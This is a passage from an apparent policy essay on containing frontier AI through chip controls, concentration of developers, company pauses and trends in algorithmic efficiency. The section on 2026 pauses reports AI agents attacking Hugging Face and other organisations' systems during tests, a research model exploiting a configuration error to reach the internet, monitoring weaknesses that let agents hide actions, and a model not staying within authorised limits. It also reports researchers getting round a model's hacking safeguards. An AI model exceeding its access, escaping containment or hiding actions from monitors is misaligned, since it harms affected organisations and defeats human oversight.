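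American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It made selling chips to China easier in January 2026, then restricted renting them in November. The November rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights. This leaves the United States relying on chip controls, and changing them every few months gives rivals a reason to wait for the next change.

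### What 12 million units can train

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, giving it 15,832 TPP. National Law Review (2026) calculates that a data centre would exceed the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200 chips, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s.

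With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is equal to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The largest cluster that needs no licence could therefore perform

7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

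in three months. The table shows how long the same cluster would need for some larger and smaller training runs. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under MIRI's draft agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 2 years |
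| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 53 years |

Training a model like Grok 4 in three months would take more than 200 times the threshold. A company could not hide such a project in a foreign data centre that followed the rule, so the rule is a serious obstacle to training leading models.

The threshold does much less to stop developers from matching older models. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then matching GPT-4's early 2023 performance would now take roughly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A cluster at the threshold could do that in less than three weeks. The four Chinese engineers in Malaysia had about 300 servers, or about three times the threshold if each held the usual eight chips. They could have stayed under it by using 90 servers and taking a little over three times as long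 to do the same work.

The calculation covers only one final training run. A company limited to 750 H100s would also need them for experiments, so it would struggle to design a good model as well as train it. On the other hand, a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get nearly twice as many operations from the same chips. It could also rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres. Training one model across them would probably make them "linked" under the rule, but running separate experiments in each might not.

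The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, according to National Law Review, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips there, though American officials could find out about it more easily. The rule also does not cover chips that are already in China. If the Institute for Progress is right that Chinese companies rent about 1 million of their 4.6 million H100-equivalents abroad, they will still have more than three quarters of their computing power after February.

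### Expected delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The clearest evidence of harm to leading Chinese developers comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies, and the dates they gave are forecasts.

Zhipu (Z.AI) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but later hoped to release it by the end of the year. One of Reuters' sources blamed this delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation. The same source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Only this second delay relates to computing power, and it had not yet happened when Reuters published its report.

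Moonshot AI is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major release would normally come around January 2027. A source estimated that Kimi K4 might instead arrive around mid-2027. The source said Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, because data centres in China could not make up the difference.

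A complete loss is the worst case, because the rule still lets Moonshot rent below the threshold and BIS may grant some licences above it. Moonshot is also looking for more computing power in Europe, where the threshold applies but data centres, unlike those in Malaysia, do not need a licence for every chip shipment. Anonymous sources may also exaggerate, either to persuade Washington that the rule goes too far or to excuse a model that was already late.

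Even a six-month delay could leave Moonshot about twice as far behind the leading American models as Chinese developers are now, if American companies kept up their present pace. Other Chinese developers would suffer less. DeepSeek trains its models in China and collected a large stock of Nvidia chips before earlier bans took effect, according to Jacobs. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

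### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls drive Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers. Every sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei money for research and another customer to test its chips. On this view, the United States gains a short delay but gives up its chokepoint, because China would have no reason to fear an export ban if it made its own chips.

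China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres, built mostly with Chinese chips. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. According to ServerNews, Huawei has put more than 1,000 of its large Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation. Huawei has sent engineers to DeepSeek's headquarters to help prepare its software for future training runs.

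Looser controls may not have prevented this. When the United States offered to license H200s in January, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. That suggests the government would protect Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely. But earlier American bans may be why it feels the need to, and there is no way to test what it would have done without them.

China is also far behind in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia supplies. If Huawei's output doubled every year and Nvidia's stayed the same, Huawei would need almost five years to catch up, and it would need longer if Nvidia's output grew, as it probably will. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle. Money and demand will not end the shortage quickly, because a memory maker needs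 experience with the stacking process as well as a factory.

China seems less constrained by buildings and electricity than by chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. The United States therefore leads by a little over two to one in data-centre capacity, but by about 16 to one in AI computing power. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because many data centres do ordinary computing, but they suggest that China could find room for many more AI chips if it could make them.

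Huawei could weaken control of the chip supply chain without matching Nvidia's worldwide production. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China would have about 3 million H100-equivalents of chips designed outside the United States by the end of 2027. A training run like Grok 4's would occupy fewer than 200,000 of them for three months. The number of chips may therefore matter less than whether thousands of Huawei chips can work together for weeks without failing, and whether developers can spare them from serving customers. ChinaTalk also warns that counting H100-equivalents ignores differences in memory and software, where Chinese chips are weaker.

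In the meantime, switching to Huawei takes engineers away from improving models, because they have to rewrite software for its chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) observes that limited computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions later.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the gap between Chinese and leading American models will probably widen in the near term, particularly because large training runs need so much computing power. Over a longer period, he thinks the move to Chinese chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign controls. Developers that have already adapted to those chips will have a head start.

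If Chan is right, the controls give a government more influence now but less later. A government might accept that if it expects the next two or three years to be the most dangerous, but it should be more worried if it wants to enforce a treaty on training for decades.

### A leading model trained on Chinese chips

Chan proposes judging Chinese self-sufficiency by how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether systems using these chips can sustain long training runs at close to the level of leading Western developers.

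The test would have to cover all of a model's training, because a developer could train a model on Nvidia chips, refine it on Huawei's and advertise it as a Chinese product. The test would also have to cover the chips' components. A model trained on Huawei chips with stockpiled Korean memory would show that Huawei's designs and software work, but China still couldn't make more of those chips once the stockpile ran out.

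One such model within a few months of the American frontier would be strong evidence that export controls can no longer keep China from training leading models. If Huawei could then make enough chips for several developers to train one every year, the November rule would have little left to restrict. If China's leading developers are still looking for Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Europe at the end of 2028, the claim that controls quickly lead to Chinese substitutes for the restricted chips will look much weaker.

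## What high training costs and few developers make possible

Chip controls stop some companies from training a leading AI model, and the cost stops nearly all the others. The few companies that can afford it are mostly American, and they usually keep their best models on servers they control. A government that wants to slow the development of leading models, or limit who uses them, has only a handful of companies to deal with. Those companies could also hold back voluntarily, as some briefly did in 2026.

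### The price of a leading model

Published figures for the cost of AI models range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to billions, mainly because they cover different things:

| What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 | $294,000 |
| Final training run of DeepSeek-V3, at rental prices | $5.6 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 | About $64 million |
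| Final training run of Grok 4, at rental prices | $490 million |
| Buying enough H100s to train Grok 4 in three months | About $3.5 billion |
| OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 | About $5 billion |

In early 2025, many people took the $5.6 million for the price of competing with American companies. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its V3 technical report by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. At $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, the chips alone would have cost more than ten times as much. DeepSeek published an even lower figure for R1 in *Nature* in 2025, but that figure excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on.

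Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumes about the same chip rent as DeepSeek's figure, so the two final runs are comparable. Grok 4 took about 88 times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek did train its model cheaply, although Grok 4 came out about half a year later and was more capable. But a newcomer could not build a model similar to DeepSeek's for $5.6 million.

A newcomer would also have to pay for research and the staff to do it. Denain and Wu estimate that research took far more of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 than final training runs did. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that research staff, counting the company stock they received, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several well-known models, including GPT-4.

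A company that buys its chips can use them for several models, so the $3.5 billion is not the cost of Grok 4 alone. But the company has to find the money before it has anything to sell, and it also needs a building, cooling and a power supply.

Training costs have probably risen since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If they kept growing at the earlier rate of 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would have cost about $1.7 billion by December 2026, though a developer that found a cheaper method could have spent much less. A few companies can raise this much. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, enough for more than 40 such runs.

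### Four companies, or about ten

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. If a company must train its own general-purpose models and have one within about three months of the best anywhere, four companies probably qualified in late 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok).

Allowing a lag of up to a year would add Meta and several Chinese developers, probably including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance, for a total of about ten. Both counts are rough, partly because companies keep some of their best models private. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months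 ahead of Chinese models.

The number of frontier models has not yet shown the explosive growth that Suleyman predicted in 2023, although he did not say exactly how powerful a model had to be to count.

With so few companies, a government could place an inspector in each one. It can also persuade them one at a time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

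Agreements are also easier to keep in a small group. As an illustration, if each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, four companies would all keep to it 66% of the time, ten would do so 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never would. In practice the chances are not independent, because a company that sees a rival cheat will probably cheat as well. Each company therefore needs to know what the others are doing, which is also easier with four.

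### Models that their makers can switch off

The developer of a hosted AI model can end access to it everywhere at once, whereas manufacturers could not turn off a steam engine or a computer after selling it. Developers have this control because the weights stay on servers, which for leading OpenAI and Anthropic models are normally in the United States, as Tech Policy Press explains. They cannot, however, take back answers that users already have.

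The US government used this power in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

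On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. It also warns that companies may be using a restricted model without realising it, because their software can pass requests to it automatically.

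According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

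The government and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. He said the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says they could all produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, the directive withdrew a model without containing the ability that had alarmed the government, because anyone could get the same help from other models.

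### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the directive. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. An employee who can open the file of weights probably receives the technology, but it is much less clear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer receives it.

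Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the directive stretched the law. In 2016 the department's export-control bureau, BIS, explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. The rules also exclude the finished, runnable form of a program from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes recover the original code from it.

That exclusion weakens what may be the government's best argument, that a foreign developer with access could distil the model. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

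Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought export law might cover some of a model's answers, because it controls information needed to develop restricted items, which could include cyberattack tools. But he doubted this would justify a ban on every use of the model. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the letter, points out that it restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

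Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored the service but left the legal question unresolved for the next model.

The directive showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which Britain's customs officers could never have done with a spinning machine. It worked because Anthropic was subject to American law and nobody else had the weights. But it did little to limit frontier development, because Anthropic still had the model and its American employees could keep developing the next one.

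Such a power is also easy to misuse. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. He wants Congress to set standards for when the government may switch off a model. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and fair.

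### A year of pauses

The frontier companies also held back several times in 2026 without a government order. In February, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

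*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, warned in July that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

The first long interruptions to AI training followed accidents. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. These pauses limited the frontier by delaying work on new models,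 but only briefly.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Steam-engine makers probably could not have agreed that quickly, because there were so many of them.

Later that month, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

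Outsiders could confirm only part of the repair work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not checked the repairs.

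OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision was costly and restricted access to the model, but it did not limit frontier development, because OpenAI had already trained the model and could still learn from it.

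Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and in December they met officials to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. So far the accord has not limited how advanced AI models become or who has access to the most advanced ones. The audits and controls might eventually give a company a reason to stop, but they do not themselves limit what it may train or release.

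On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this one not following an accident. The company had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. According to UA.News, Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued and would recover some of the lost time.

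In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted laws that would apply to every company. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that one of his proposals would prevent a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

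OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain, arguing that large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. If he is right, the rules would reduce competition, but they would also make frontier AI easier to control by keeping the number of developers small. A government may therefore have to accept less competition if it wants to contain AI.

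### How much delay a pause buys

The frontier advances whenever any company trains a better model, so a pause at one company delays progress only until a rival catches up. If the leading company pauses while its nearest rival carries on, the next advance comes later by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If the rival is one month behind, a six-week pause delays the next advance by only one month. A pause by a company that was not ahead may cause no delay.

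This makes it hard to say how far Anthropic's six-week postponement, or OpenAI's pauses, slowed the frontier. They slowed those companies' own models, but their American rivals were rarely more than a few months behind. If all four frontier companies stopped together, the nearest rivals would be Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind. A joint pause could therefore delay the frontier by half a year or more, though Meta would also have to join if it was closer than the Chinese companies. This is the strongest reason to think that concentration helps containment, because four or five companies could plausibly agree to such a pause and a hundred could not.

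Each company still has a reason to wait for the others. Anthropic's February policy requires it to pause only if it is well ahead. That makes sense for one company, since pausing without a lead achieves little and hurts the company a lot. But if all four companies adopted the same policy, they would rarely have to pause, because leads that large are uncommon.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit, domestic and foreign competition, and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI did put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead with its sale on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the training delay, and now has public shareholders who may object to another delay.

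Amodei argues that competition can also encourage restraint, through what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits who value that practice, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing them. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pursues this strategy by racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He may be right about hiring, but a rival loses much less by copying a safety test than by copying a six-week delay.

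Because there are so few frontier companies, it has been easy for them to agree that they should slow down, but competition has so far kept their pauses short. The interruptions to training in 2026 lasted weeks, most followed accidents, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from customers was more open-ended, but it did not stop OpenAI from training another model.

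According to UA.News, Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay, because Anthropic would be choosing to fall further behind after its rivals had had time to catch up.

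## How research and researchers make a capability cheaper to reproduce

When a leading AI company pauses, its last model keeps getting cheaper to match, because researchers elsewhere find ways to train an equally good one with less compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If training a model used to take 1,000 chips running for a month and an equally capable one now takes 500, efficiency has doubled. They report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

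Other estimates of the yearly gain go as high as 60 times. A government that controls the largest clusters might keep a new capability expensive for four or five years at the slow end of that range, but for little more than a year at the fast end.

### Where the gains come from

Some of the gains come from better architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside a model. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which processes all the words in a passage together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

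Researchers have also made many smaller changes to the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of them one at a time to measure how much each contributed, and found that most improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlap, all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

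Better training methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for this choice that favoured models too large for their data, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction cut the computation needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 3.7.

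Better data may have contributed more to training efficiency than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text raised efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The 2025 one came from a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a separate model to pick out the pages most likely to help.

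Patel and Han's largest experiments used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also point out that much research on model design made it possible to use more compute by keeping large training runs from breaking down, and was never meant to save compute.

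The last source of gains is post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved their results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. Those models cost more to run because they write far more text for each answer. A developer can also improve its training data with answers from a stronger model, so some apparent research progress comes from imitating that model.

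### Measuring the speed

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. They fitted an equation to data on hundreds of language models, relating performance to model size, amount of data and year. The estimate covers only the main stage of training, not reasoning or other post-training.

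Anson Ho, who led that study, has since criticised it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The equation assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which he calls clearly false. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a central estimate of sixfold a year. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each model, and related that score to training compute:

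*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score, *F* is the compute in FLOP, *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. When *b* rises by Δ*b*, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. The estimates are 0.297 for the yearly rise in *b* and 0.168 for *k*, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6, each year.

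The estimate of *k* is weak. Ho and colleagues could estimate it only from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, because a fair comparison needs models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The second generation implies a fourfold gain each year and the third a twentyfold gain, a difference the researchers cannot explain. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

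MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and measures how steeply the required compute falls. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average using weights the researcher chose by judgement was about 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

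He checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version of Qwen3 appeared seven and a half months after a version of Qwen2.5, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on most tests. That fits the faster estimates. But the newer model cost more to use because it wrote much more text to reach its answers.

### Catching up is a different question

The largest reason for the disagreement is that some studies measure progress at the frontier and others measure the falling cost of matching an existing model. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can learn from the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, while MIRI included them. Including them is right for assessing containment, because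 a rival trying to reproduce a capability will use whatever help it can get.

The higher figures have problems of their own. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the tests themselves, which makes them look better than they are. The method also counts differences between companies as progress over time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. OpenAI was better than xAI at turning compute into performance, but the method would treat the difference as one month of progress, which implies a yearly gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million-fold.

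Older research on image recognition had a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. A hard one makes them look responsible for almost all the progress.

Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says he might give a different figure on another day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025.

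### How much is secret

If one company can be several times as efficient as another, it matters whether the advantage comes from published research or from something the company keeps to itself. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, release date, developer and an unexplained remainder.

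At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start. No private technique came close to offsetting a difference that large, which supports the view that chip controls can hold back the most capable models.

Progress shared by the whole field produced a 7.5-fold gain over the period. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate, when measured between the midpoints of the first and last groups of models. But nearly all of the gain had appeared by the middle of the period, and when Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers, the shared gain was about twofold, with a margin of error that included no gain.

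Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft's models were about 61 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth, after allowing for release date. Luck, specialisation and imitation probably explain some of this. Imitation matters because Mertens and colleagues count learning from a stronger "teacher" model as part of a company's efficiency advantage. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, relied heavily on text written by other models.

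Secret techniques therefore seem to matter most below the frontier, where developers try to fit an existing ability into a smaller model. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest exam score fell 50-fold, with companies' own techniques and shared progress contributing about equally. A newcomer without those techniques would get only part of that reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

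The study excludes reasoning models and relies on outsiders' estimates of the compute used for several models whose developers haven't disclosed it, including GPT-4.5. When Mertens and colleagues removed those estimates, compute was still the main driver of frontier performance.

### From $500 million to $5 million

A simple formula shows what the competing estimates imply. If a capability costs *C*<sub>0</sub> to train today and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it costs

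*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table applies this to a capability that costs $500 million, about the price of Grok 4's final training run.

| Fall in compute each year | Source | Years until it costs $5 million | Years until it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
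| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If the price of the training run falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it would cost $5 million in two years, which thousands of companies and nearly every state could afford. In four years it would cost $50,000, within reach of a small criminal group.

The uncertainty within each study is greater than the differences between the studies. Under MIRI's range of 2 to 200, the price would fall to $5 million in anywhere from ten months to six and a half years. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, the price would never fall.

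Chips also get cheaper, which the formula leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Including this improvement would bring the $5 million date forward by a year in the slowest case but only by about a month in the fastest.

However, the formula covers only a single successful training run, not failed attempts, experiments or salaries. It also assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate, although there must be some size below which a model can't have the ability.

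### Gains that depend on scale

The most serious doubt about the formula concerns *g*. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas the threefold yearly rate implies 22,000-fold. Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. They get a total gain of about 3,360-fold when they extend their results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable models gives for 2023. The transformer and the corrected training rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest runs of 2023 used far more compute than the trend figure.

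If they are right, researchers made one or two important discoveries rather than steadily finding new savings, and developers got more out of those discoveries each year by spending more on compute. Developers with small budgets gained much less.

A model that costs $500 million today is already a transformer, so switching to transformers can't make it cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger modern models. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The past threefold rate could therefore overstate how quickly today's capabilities will get cheaper.

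This result is tentative. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the results for large models are extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for this kind of effect in their own data and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training, which may account for most of the recent savings.

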